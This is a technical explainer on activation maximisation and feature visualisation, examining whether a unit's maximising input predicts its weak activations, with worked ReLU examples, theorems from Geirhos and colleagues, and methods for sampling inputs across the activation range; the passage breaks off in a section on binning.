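# Activation maximisation and what it reveals about a neuron's behaviour at small activations

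## Activation maximisation and the range of a unit's responses

Activation maximisation is a method for explaining a single component of a neural network by finding the input that activates it most strongly. Researchers use it mostly on networks that process images, because the result is then a picture that a person can look at. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it with a classic neuroscience experiment. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found that edges at a particular orientation made one cell fire strongly.

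Activation maximisation produces a picture of what activates a unit most strongly. Very few real inputs activate the unit that strongly. Most inputs that activate it do so weakly, and the picture may or may not represent them.

### What a unit computes

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A *unit* produces one number in the new list. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, then sums the products and a constant, the bias. The unit then applies an activation function to this sum, its *pre-activation* z. A simple and common activation function is ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The word "unit" also covers features that researchers extract from a trained network, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations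 as a sum of a few learned features.

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example without biases. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its pre-activation is 0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6, or about 0.67, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Another unit has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is about −3.02 and its output is 0. A pre-activation of −0.01 would also have given an output of 0, so only the value before ReLU shows how close an inactive unit came to activating.

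Many image networks are convolutional. A convolutional unit applies the same weights at every position of the image, producing a grid of values called its activation map. The unit as a whole is called a *channel*. Feucht and Bau point out that some writers use "neuron" for a single position in the map and others use it for the whole channel.

To rank images by how strongly they activate a channel, we have to reduce the channel's activation map to a single number for each image. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, mention the mean and the maximum as the usual options. The choice matters for small values. For example, a 7 × 7 map with 4.9 at one position and zeros elsewhere has the same mean as a map with 0.1 everywhere, but their maxima are 4.9 and 0.1. An image with a low mean activation may therefore contain a small patch that activates the channel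 very strongly.

### Searching for the strongest input

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced activation maximisation as an optimisation problem. Write f(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on the input x, with the trained weights held fixed. The aim is to find

x* = argmax f(x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the length of the input as a vector of pixel values and ρ is a constant. Without some such limit there may be no maximum, because a scaled-up copy of a good input can score higher still. By "activation" Erhan and colleagues meant the pre-activation. With ReLU this has a practical advantage: ReLU is flat below zero, so a search that starts where the unit is silent would get no hint about which way to go.

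For a unit in the first layer the answer follows directly from the weights, since the best input of a given length is proportional to them. Suppose the first unit in the example above reads the input itself. The vector (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) has length 0.75. Among all inputs of that length the best is about (0.24, −0.01, 0.71), which gives 0.80 instead of 0.67. Deeper units have no such formula, and the usual method is gradient ascent:

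1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Compute f(x) and its gradient, which gives for each pixel the rate at which f would rise if that pixel rose slightly.
3. Move the image a small step along the gradient: x ← x + ε ∂f/∂x, where ε is the step size.
4. Rescale the image to length ρ and repeat until f hardly rises any more.

This is much like training a network, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes.

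A limit on length alone does not usually produce a readable picture for a modern image classifier. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised without any constraint for the "bell pepper" output of the classifier CaffeNet. CaffeNet labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees fine-grained noise. Researchers therefore add constraints, often by subtracting a penalty R(x) for unnatural images and maximising f(x) − R(x). Most of the literature calls the result a feature visualisation.

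Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, sort the constraints into three families:

- Frequency penalties discourage large differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at every step. They also suppress real edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, scaling and rotating the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns which still work after a small movement survive. For their own pictures Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees.
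- Learned priors restrict the search to images that resemble real ones according to a second model, such as an image generator. This gives the most realistic pictures, at the price that nobody can be sure what came from the unit and what from the generator.

Olah and colleagues also searched over the image's Fourier coefficients (the strengths of the waves that add up to the image) instead of its pixels, which made the pictures much clearer. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) still combine Fourier coefficients with random transformations, for both convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

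So in practice x* is the image that maximises f among the kinds of image the researcher allows. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that hand-designed constraints may introduce biases from outside the network. This objection applies even when x* is used only to study the unit's strongest response, and not its weaker ones.

### Restarts and multiple maxima

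The function f can have many peaks over the space of images, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one its starting point leads to. Erhan and colleagues tried nine random starts per unit, on networks trained on handwritten digits or on natural image patches of 12 × 12 pixels. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern, with nearly the same activation. With patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged on one optimum. For such cases, they suggested averaging the results, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

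Nguyen and colleagues report that optimisation from different starting points often converges to similar images, but a unit may still respond strongly to several distinct kinds of input, so similar images don't show that it responds to only one. For example, one face unit in CaffeNet responds to both human and lion faces. Olah and colleagues addressed this by optimising several images at once and adding a term that rewards differences between them. In one case, the single optimised image suggested that the unit detected the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes, and what remained was mostly fur texture. Real images that activated the unit supported this, including one of a spoon with fur-like texture and colour.

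The restart that reaches the highest activation is also not always the most informative. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a brain encoder, a network that predicts the activity of a person's brain from what the person sees. They maximised the average predicted activity of a whole brain region rather than the activity of a single neuron. For the fusiform face area, a region that responds to faces, all the restarts produced face-like features, but the researchers judged by eye that the image with the highest activation did not show the clearest face. They recommend choosing representative images by inspection.

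The same experiment suggests how far x* can lie from ordinary inputs. The optimised image produced a predicted face area of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a real face. This factor of four is only a rough guide because it comes from a single photograph. Still, an optimised image can push a unit well outside its activation range, the range of values it takes over a dataset.

### Top examples from a dataset

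The main alternative is to run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly they activate the unit, and display the top few, commonly nine. This requires no optimisation.

These dataset examples are real images, so artefacts are not a concern, but they are ambiguous. If a picture of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. Nguyen and colleagues also note that the top nine images may show only one of several things the unit responds to. Optimisation can help with this ambiguity because it adds only what raises the activation and leaves out features that merely tend to accompany the cause in photographs. Researchers therefore often show optimised images and dataset examples side by side.

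Both methods show only the top of a unit's range. MILAN, an automatic method for describing units in words, uses the 15 images with the highest activation, which Oikarinen and Weng calculate is 0.03% of the ImageNet validation set. An appendix to *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduces another labelling method, shows random samples from wider bands for the units that were easiest to interpret. The labels matched the top 0.1% of images well, but images from the top 1% and the top 5% began to show quite different concepts, only slightly related to the label.

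Dataset examples, unlike optimised images, can be drawn from anywhere in a unit's range of activations. Olah and colleagues illustrated this in 2017 with a figure for one unit of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Between an image optimised for the lowest activation and one optimised for the highest, the figure shows four groups of real images: those with the minimum activation, slightly negative activations, slightly positive activations, and the maximum activation. They observed that optimisation generally yields one extremely positive example and perhaps one very negative one. It therefore leaves out the images that activate the unit only slightly.

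### How a unit's activations are distributed

Many units' responses fall mostly in this middle range. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) counted the nonzero outputs in transformers with ReLU. On an average input, only 3.0% of the outputs were nonzero in T5-Base, a language model, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16, an image model. Before training, the figure is about 50%, as expected with random weights. In the first layer of a T5 model, every unit was active at least occasionally, but about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens (the pieces of text the model processes), so the low averages did not come from a few very active units among many that never activate.

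The positive values are very uneven. Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found in *Curve Detectors* that one curve-detecting unit was active in 11% of cases, usually very weakly, and that the frequency of its positive values fell off exponentially. If positive values follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the share of them above a level t is e^(−t/μ). If such a unit is active on 110,000 of a million inputs, its largest value will typically be about 12μ. Half of all positive values lie below 0.69μ, which is under 6% of the maximum, and only about one in 400 exceeds half the maximum. Not every unit has an exponential tail, but when one does, its top nine images come from a very small fraction of its positive responses.

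These counts are for ReLU. Current language models mostly use smoother activation functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) reports that activations in such models are still sparse in effect, so most are close to zero rather than exactly zero. Many of these models also multiply two weighted sums together in each neuron, and the result can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each such neuron as two units, one for each sign, each with its own maximum and its own weak activations.

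### Polysemantic units and superposition

A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds to two or more unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. The diversity term revealed all three, but a search for high activations is unlikely to find something that only ever activates the unit weakly.

One proposed cause is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Because the directions overlap, a readout of one feature also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is present. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this effect interference. In a unit devoted mainly to one feature, interference would appear as small activations on inputs unrelated to that feature.

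Polysemantic units do not imply superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features that do not overlap at all can still make units polysemantic if their directions are not aligned with the units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats superposition in large language models as an open hypothesis.

How polysemantic a unit appears can depend on which part of its activation range is sampled. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this on Google's language model Gemma 3 4B by measuring how well the inputs that activate one neuron can be told apart from others. On top activations, the neurons scored about as well as features from a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the layer with sparsely active features. When the samples came from the whole distribution, the neurons' scores dropped noticeably compared with those of the transcoder features.

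### The question about small activations

What can we infer from x* about the inputs x for which f(x) is positive but small compared with the unit's maximum? There are three possible answers.

Inputs that activate a unit weakly may contain weaker versions of what appears in x*, the input that maximises its activation. If x* shows a curve, for example, these inputs would contain curves that are faint, partly hidden or at slightly the wrong angle. People tend to read feature visualisations this way without being told to. If this reading is right, a description based on x* applies across the unit's whole positive range, and inputs differ only in how closely they match it.

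A unit can respond strongly to what the maximising input x* shows and weakly to something else. Oikarinen and Weng give an example from ResNet-50, an image classifier, where neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. A description based on x* would be accurate at high activations but would miss the dogs. Neuron 140 in the same layer is a borderline case, because it responds to birds across nearly its whole range but to different types of bird at different levels. Whether that is one thing or several depends on how broad a description one accepts.

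The weakly activating inputs may have nothing in common that a person could name. Their activations might come from interference among many unrelated features, each adding a little. In that case, there would be no second description to find, and even a perfect account of x*, the input that maximises the unit's activation, would not help predict which inputs produce small values.

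## What a monotone activation function guarantees and what it does not

A function is monotone if raising its input never lowers its output. ReLU is monotone, so it never reverses the order of two inputs' pre-activations. Above zero it leaves the pre-activation unchanged, so wherever the unit is active, maximising its output is the same as maximising its pre-activation. The positive values then look like a single scale, with x* at the top and progressively poorer matches below, which lends some support to the idea that weakly activating inputs are weaker versions of x*. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues hoped that the maximising pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) quotes this hope among others and proves that it is not guaranteed for most kinds of function.

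### Where the argument works

Suppose a unit takes the input directly and has no bias, so f(x) = ReLU(w · x). The weighted sum w · x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. Among inputs of a fixed length, the sum is largest when θ = 0, so x* points along w. With w = (3, 4) and inputs of length 1, x* is (0.6, 0.8) and gives an activation of 5.

For this unit, x* and its activation f(x*) determine the activation for every other input. Since x* has length 1, f(x) = ReLU(f(x*) × (x · x*)). In the example, the expression inside the ReLU is 5 × (0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, which is the original weighted sum.

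A fainter copy of x* also behaves as one would expect. Multiplying x* by 0.1 lowers the activation from 5 to 0.5. (If pixel values count up and down from mid-grey, this means cutting the picture's contrast to a tenth.) Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, proved that the same holds for a ReLU network of any depth, provided that no layer adds a constant:

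f(ax) = a f(x) for every a ≥ 0

The proof follows the factor a through the network. Multiplying a layer's input by a multiplies its weighted sums by a. ReLU preserves the factor because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which values are positive. Connections that skip layers also preserve it, since they only add or join lists of numbers.

*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) checked the scaling property in a trained network with 0.82 million parameters. The network uses leaky ReLU, which scales in the same way as ReLU but has a small slope below zero. For factors between 0.3 and 8, the relative error was below 0.0001. A single LayerNorm destroyed the property, raising the error to about 0.9. LayerNorm divides the values in a layer by a measure of their spread for that input, so a fainter input gets a smaller divisor and comes out as strong as before.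 In a network with such layers, fading x* may hardly lower the activation.

Mohan and Markou removed the constants to build networks that clean noisy images at any noise level. The image classifiers usually studied with activation maximisation, such as GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, have constants in nearly every layer. Even where scaling holds exactly, it only describes scaled copies of x*, and other inputs can produce the same small activation.

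### How many inputs share a small activation

All the inputs that give a unit the same activation form a *level set*. For w = (3, 4), the input 0.1 x* = (0.06, 0.08) gives 0.5. So does (0.856, −0.517), which has the same length as x* but is at 84 degrees to it. This second input gives 0.5 because it produces an excitation of 2.57 and an inhibition of 2.07.

For inputs of equal length and a unit without a bias, the activation as a fraction of the maximum is simply cos θ. The square of that fraction is the share of the input's squared length that lies along x*:

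| Activation, as a share of the maximum | Angle to x* | Share of squared length along x* |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26° | 81% |
| 50% | 60° | 25% |
| 10% | 84° | 1% |
| 1% | 89.4° | 0.01% |

An input at 90% of the maximum has to resemble x*. At 10%, only 1% of the input's squared length lies along x*, and the other 99% can lie in any direction perpendicular to it. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which leaves 150,527 dimensions perpendicular to x*.

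In 150,528 dimensions, a direction picked at random is almost perpendicular to x*. Its cosine with x* is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026, and is positive half the time. Photographs are far from random, so this figure doesn't apply to them, but it shows that an input can make a linear unit slightly active without resembling x*.

The hopeful reading is therefore true of this unit in a strict sense, because every input that activates it contains some positive amount of x*. That amount can be calculated from the numbers. But feature visualisations are meant to be looked at, and someone who looks at the two pictures may see nothing in common.

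A bias changes how closely an input must match x* to activate the unit weakly. With a bias of −2, the example unit computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2) and its maximum falls to 3. An input of length 1 now needs a weighted sum of 2.5 to reach an activation of 0.5, which puts it at 60 degrees to x*. That activation is a sixth of the maximum, and without the bias, an input that reached a sixth of the maximum would be at about 80 degrees. A negative bias therefore reduces the activation for the poorest matches to zero, and the inputs that still activate the unit weakly are somewhat more like x*. A positive bias has the opposite effect. With a bias of +1, an input perpendicular to x* gives an activation of 1.

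### What earlier layers change

Deeper units raise a harder problem. Such a unit is still monotone in its own pre-activation, but the pre-activation need not be monotone in the input. Take a tiny image with two pixels, p on the left and q on the right. Two units in the first layer compute ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(q − p), and a unit in the second layer computes

f = ReLU(5 × ReLU(p − q) + 1 × ReLU(q − p))

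The network has no biases, and both second-layer weights are positive. Among images of length 1, the activation is highest, at 7.07, for x* = (0.71, −0.71), which is light on the left and dark on the right. Its exact negative, dark on the left and light on the right, activates the neuron weakly, at 1.41, a fifth of the maximum.

This happens because the two images activate different first-layer units. The gradient of f is (5, −5) when p is larger than q and (−1, 1) when q is larger. If q stays at 1 while p rises from 0 to 2, f falls from 1 to 0 and then climbs to 5. Because the network has no biases, multiplying an image by a positive factor still multiplies f by the same factor, but f's values along one direction can't be used to predict its values along another.

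The same happens on a large scale in real ReLU networks. As Mohan and colleagues explain, once we know which ReLUs are on for an input x, the whole network reduces to a single affine function, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. For one unit that is active on x, we can write it as

f(x) = w(x) · x + b(x)

where the weights w(x) and the constant b(x) change whenever an earlier ReLU switches on or off. If the search limits only the length of the input, x* still points along the local weights at x* itself (except where x* falls exactly on a switching point). It carries no information about the local weights anywhere else.

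*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) calls each region with fixed weights a polytope. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, but neighbouring polytopes usually compute similar functions because only one unit differs between them.

Once there are biases, even fading x* can have odd effects. Let a be the contrast of the image, from 0 for plain grey to 1 for x*, and suppose that three earlier units switch on at different contrasts:

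f = ReLU(ReLU(a) − 2 ReLU(a − 0.2) + 4 ReLU(a − 0.4))

The activation is 1.8 at full contrast and falls to 0 as the contrast drops to 0.4. It then rises to 0.2 at a contrast of 0.2 and falls to 0 again as the image fades out. A researcher who tested only a contrast of 0.4 would wrongly conclude that faint copies of x* do not activate the unit.

Black and colleagues looked for such switching points in InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. They scaled a hidden layer's activations up and down and measured the density of polytope boundaries along the way. In the two images they plot, the density peaked at about half the original activation, which is therefore where later units switch on and off most often. They found a similar shell of boundaries in every direction they tried, including random ones, but none in untrained networks. They conclude that the boundaries mark the lower limit of the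 range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

Their evidence is mixed, though, because scaling activations up also changed the network's classification in regions with few boundaries, so crossing boundaries is not the only thing that affects it. They also found directions in InceptionV1 and in the language model GPT-2 Small that seemed to keep one meaning across many polytopes. Such a direction is the favourable case for x*, because the local weights change too little to matter.

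Geirhos and colleagues (2023) tested whether optimised and natural images activate the same units in the earlier layers of Inception-V1. For output units, each of which represents one class of object, they compared the activations produced by the class's feature visualisation with those produced by photographs of that class. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as the activations for photographs of different classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test covered ten classes and used photographs that the network classified correctly, so these photographs hardly activated their class's output unit weakly. If even they activate different earlier units from x*, we have little reason to expect that weakly activating photographs activate the same ones as x*.

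The same researchers also deliberately altered a ResNet-50 by adding a second term, ReLU(v · x + b), to each unit in one layer. They made the bias so negative that the term stayed at zero for natural images. An optimised image activates a unit much more strongly than natural images do, so it switches the term on. All 512 units in the layer then produced nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy did not change. Nobody suggests that ordinary training produces anything so extreme, but the alteration uses only a ReLU and a bias, and it makes x* unrelated to what the unit does on any natural image.

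### A unit with two cues

Depth and biases are not needed for x* to miss most of what a unit responds to. Let s be the amount of snow in an image and d the amount of dog, each between 0 and 1, and let

f = ReLU(10s + 3d)

An image has limited room, so s + d can be at most 1. The maximum is 10, for an image of pure snow (s = 1, d = 0). An image full of dog gives 3.

Gradient ascent ends at snow from any starting point. If it starts from an image full of dog, replacing a hundredth of the image with snow adds 0.1 to the activation and removes 0.03, so the activation rises and keeps rising until no dog remains. Restarts do not reveal the dog because there is only one peak. A term that rewards diversity among several images would reveal it only if the researcher made the term strong enough to outweigh the drop in activation from 10 to 3.

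Now suppose that out of every 1,000 images, 1 contains snow alone and 50 contain a dog alone, with the amounts spread evenly between 0 and 1. All 50 dog images give activations between 0 and 3. The snow image gives an activation between 0 and 10, which has a 30% chance of being below 3. Among activations between 0 and 3, the share that comes from dogs is therefore

50 / (50 + 0.3) = 99.4%

and every activation above 3 comes from snow. In a million images, the top nine would all be snow, with activations of about 9.9 or higher. Of the top 1% of images, about 92% would be dogs.

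Every step here is monotone, since ReLU is monotone and f never falls when either s or d rises. Still, the description "responds to snow" is correct for the maximum and wrong for 98% of the images that activate the unit. The ResNet-50 neuron that activates strongly for skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals is a real unit of this general kind.

The constraint also affects how much x* hides. If snow and dog did not compete for room, the best image would have s = 1 and d = 1, with an activation of 13. It would show a dog in the snow, but the two would look equally important. If the limit were on length, so that s² + d² = 1, then x* would be about (0.96, 0.29), and the faint dog would correctly indicate that the weight on dog is about a third of the weight on snow. Real images are closer to the case where snow and dog compete for room, because two objects cannot occupy the same pixels.

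### Below zero, and other activation functions

For the unit with w = (3, 4), the input −x* has a pre-activation of −5, and (0.8, −0.6) has a pre-activation of 0. ReLU maps both to 0, even though the first is the opposite of x* and the second is orthogonal to it. The output therefore ranks only the inputs that activate the unit.

Maximising the pre-activation avoids the zero gradient on the flat part of the chosen unit's own ReLU, but not on the flat parts of earlier units' ReLUs. When an earlier unit is inactive, no gradient passes back through it, so the gradient doesn't reflect any benefit from activating that unit, and the search can stop short of the true maximum.

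*Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) describes one remedy. The network computes activations with its ordinary ReLUs, while a copy with the same weights computes the gradients with leaky ones. On ResNet18, this led to class visualisations with higher activations. The visualisation software documented in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* uses a simpler method, replacing the ReLUs during the first 16 iterations with "redirected" ones that let gradients through. Both remedies help to find x*, but they don't add any information about weak activations.

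Other activation functions treat small values differently. GELU multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. SiLU, also called swish, multiplies z by the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logistic function and tanh are older choices that saturate, or level off, at both ends.

| Pre-activation z | ReLU | GELU | SiLU | Logistic | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
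| −1.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.27 | 0.18 | −0.91 |
| −0.25 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.11 | 0.44 | −0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 4.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

GELU is not monotone. Its output falls to about −0.17 at z = −0.75 and then returns towards zero as z becomes more negative. SiLU does the same, with a minimum of about −0.28 at z = −1.28. A GELU output of −0.10 could therefore come from an input that almost activates the unit or from one that pushes z far below zero. If gradient ascent on the output starts at z = −1.5, it moves away from x*, because the output there rises as z falls. Maximising the pre-activation avoids this problem.

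GELU and SiLU both preserve order above zero, so the argument about ReLU still applies there, except that their output isn't exactly proportional to the pre-activation. A tenth of the pre-activation gives about 7% of the output with GELU and 6% with SiLU, instead of the 10% ReLU gives.

Saturating functions never reverse the order of two inputs either, but with them a faint picture need not produce a small activation. In the last two rows of the table, z falls from 5 to 0.5, as it would for a copy of x* at a tenth of the contrast, but the logistic output falls only from 0.99 to 0.62. If there is no bias, even a blank input gives 0.5. An output of 0.1 requires a pre-activation of −2.2, so an input that leaves such a unit weakly active is one that opposes the pattern in x*.

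Some language-model neurons multiply two weighted sums together, so their activation is not a monotone function of a single pre-activation. If one of the sums first passes through ReLU and there are no biases, dividing the input by 10 divides the activation by 100.

### What the extremes of a function determine

Geirhos and colleagues asked more generally how well a user can predict a function f from its highest and lowest values and the inputs where it reaches them. This is more information than activation maximisation gives, since it includes the exact minimum as well as the exact maximum. The inputs are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. The user may apply any rule to predict f from these extremes, and may also know what class of functions f belongs to.

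A crude rule that predicts the midpoint between the minimum and the maximum for every input is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem shows that, for several broad classes of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every function f in such a class and every rule, the class contains another function with the same extremes on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some input. A second theorem shows that no rule can guarantee success even at the easier task of predicting whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum.

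The proof needs only two simple functions. With a single input x between 0 and 1, they can be

f₁ = ReLU(2x − 1) and f₂ = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The second climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and neither ever decreases. At x = 0.5, f₁ is at its minimum and f₂ at its maximum, so any prediction for that point must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them. (Both have flat stretches, so the extremes are not unique, but giving those stretches a tiny slope would fix that and barely change the values.)

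Their results for the different classes are as follows:

| What the user knows about f | Can the extremes give a close prediction of f(x)? | Can they show whether f(x) is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine, like a ReLU network | No | No |
| It is monotone in every input number | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
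| It changes at a rate of at most L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is affine, with two or more inputs | No, with exceptions | No, with exceptions |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes, exactly | Yes |

In this table, "monotone" means that increasing any pixel never lowers f, or that increasing any pixel never raises f. This is a stronger condition than having a monotone activation function. The two-pixel unit fails it, although all its activation functions are monotone. The theorem shows that even functions that meet this condition are unpredictable between their extremes.

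The result for affine functions differs from the case of w = (3, 4), where x* revealed everything, because the input is constrained differently. Geirhos and colleagues limit each input separately to the range from 0 to 1. Under that limit, a weighted sum is largest when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0, regardless of how large the weights are. The maximum therefore reveals the signs of the weights but not their sizes. Geirhos and colleagues note that without such limits the maximum would be proportional to the weight vector, and that a penalty in the search could have a similar effect.

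The counterexample for two inputs uses the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂. Both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first gives 1 and the second gives 0. The proof lists other positions of the extremes, including a minimum at (0, 0), as exceptions where the user can recover the function completely. That exception does not hold when the maximum is at (1, 1). Without the limit on room, 10s + 3d and 3s + 10d both rise from 0 at (0, 0) to 13 at (1, 1), but snow alone (s = 1, d = 0) gives 10 in the first and 3 in the second. Affine functions are therefore somewhat harder to recover than the list of exceptions implies.

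The theorem also applies to showing several top images from a dataset instead of one optimised image. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest points and differ greatly even near those points.

These are all worst-case results. They show that a misleading function exists, but not how often training produces one. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are too simple to dismiss as oddities, but they also call the average case an open problem. They discuss experiments in which people who had seen feature visualisations did better than chance at judging which of two photographs activated a unit more strongly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because people's guesses can be right for the particular units tested. It also shows little about weak activations, because one photograph in each pair had an extremely high activation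 and the other an extremely low one.

If linearity makes x* informative, people should find units that behave more linearly easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could predict the activations. Starting from strongly activating photographs, they ran gradient ascent and measured how much the gradient turned from step to step. People tended to make better predictions for units whose gradient turned less over the first steps (a rank correlation of −0.36). The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, and a different measure of linearity showed almost no correlation (0.02). The researchers call this very preliminary evidence. The test also covered only activations above those of the top photographs, not small activations.

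### Conditions for inferring weak activations from x*

The formula f(x) = ReLU(f(x*) × (x · x*)), for x* of length 1, predicts small activations exactly under three conditions:

- The weakly activating inputs meet the same local weights as x*. This is true of a unit that reads the input directly. In a deeper ReLU network it holds for inputs that switch on the same earlier units.
- The search limits the length of the input. Limits on single pixels, or on the room in the image, can hide weights that matter for weak activations.
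- There is no bias and no normalisation such as LayerNorm between the input and the unit.

A bias does little harm if the other conditions hold, because one more measurement is enough to find it. In the example with a bias of −2, the activation is 3 for x* and 0.5 for a copy at half the contrast. Halving the contrast halves the weighted sum and lowers the activation by 2.5, so the full weighted sum is 5 and the bias is 3 − 5 = −2. Measuring a third contrast would test whether the activation follows a straight line. A departure from the line would show that other units switch on or off as the contrast changes.

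Suppose the local weights vary, but f changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then any input x is at least (f(x*) − f(x))/L away from x*. Weakly activating inputs must therefore lie some distance from x*, but the bound does not indicate in which direction.

Reading x* as a picture of the unit's weak activations also depends on the data, because most of the inputs that activate the unit weakly must be weaker versions of what x* shows. If we swap the frequencies in the two-cue example, the function and x* stay the same, but out of every 1,000 images, 50 now contain snow alone and 1 contains a dog alone. About 15 of the snow images and the single dog image have activations between 0 and 3, so snow accounts for 94% of these weak activations instead of 0.6%.

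## Sampling real inputs across the whole activation range

The most direct way to check whether weakly activating inputs resemble x* is to look at a random sample of them, because the answer depends partly on how common different inputs are. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) did this for neurons in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. The first five steps below follow the appendix to their article, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The sixth corrects for some bins holding far more inputs than others.

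1. Run the network on a large dataset and record the unit's activation on every input. Goh and colleagues used held-out images from the same source as the training data.
2. Divide the range into bins. Theirs had equal widths and ran from the most negative pre-activation to the most positive.
3. Draw the same number of inputs at random from each bin. Filling the outermost bins can take millions of inputs, because very high and very low values are so rare.
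4. Shuffle the inputs and hide their activations from the person who will label them.
5. Let the labeller look through the inputs, choose categories, and then assign each input to one of them.
6. Weight each bin by its true size. If bin b holds a share W_b of the inputs that activate the unit, and a share p_b of its labelled inputs shows a concept, then the concept's share among all activating inputs is the sum of W_b × p_b over the bins.

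The fourth step matters because a labeller who knows that an image comes from the top of the range may look harder for the expected concept. Even without such a hint, people find patterns in unrelated inputs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether they were a neuron's top ten or a random ten. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten sets and 14% of the random sets. In another 38% of the random sets, only one annotator found a pattern. Some annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others. A study of weak activations therefore needs random sets as a control and more than one labeller.

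### How many inputs a bin needs

If a share p of the n inputs drawn from a bin shows a concept, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For example, Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of 50 CLIP neurons to be interpretable. The formula gives a margin of 12 percentage points, which matches their reported interval of 64% to 88%.

The formula fails when p is close to 0 or 1. If none of the n inputs shows the concept, we can instead ask how common the concept could be and still have a 5% chance of not appearing:

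| Inputs labelled per bin | Margin when half show the concept | Upper limit when none do |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±22 points | 14% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 6% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 0.7% |

Fifty to a hundred inputs per bin are enough to show that one concept dominates the low bins and another the high ones, but a sample of that size can miss a rare concept.

Labelling this many inputs for many units is expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a study in which people judged explanations of vision neurons. The researchers used importance sampling, drawing some inputs more often than others and correcting for this afterwards. This reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about 30, and a better way of combining several people's answers reduced it by another factor of 5. Together, these changes cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Drawing equal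 numbers of inputs from unequal bins and then weighting them is a simple form of importance sampling.

### Equal-width and quantile bins

Whether a sample reveals both of a unit's roles can depend on the bin edges. In the two-cue unit's original mix, a million images include 1,000 of snow, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 10, and 50,000 of dogs, with activations spread evenly from 0 to 3. Quantile bins hold equal numbers of inputs, so each of the ten below contains a tenth of the positive activations.

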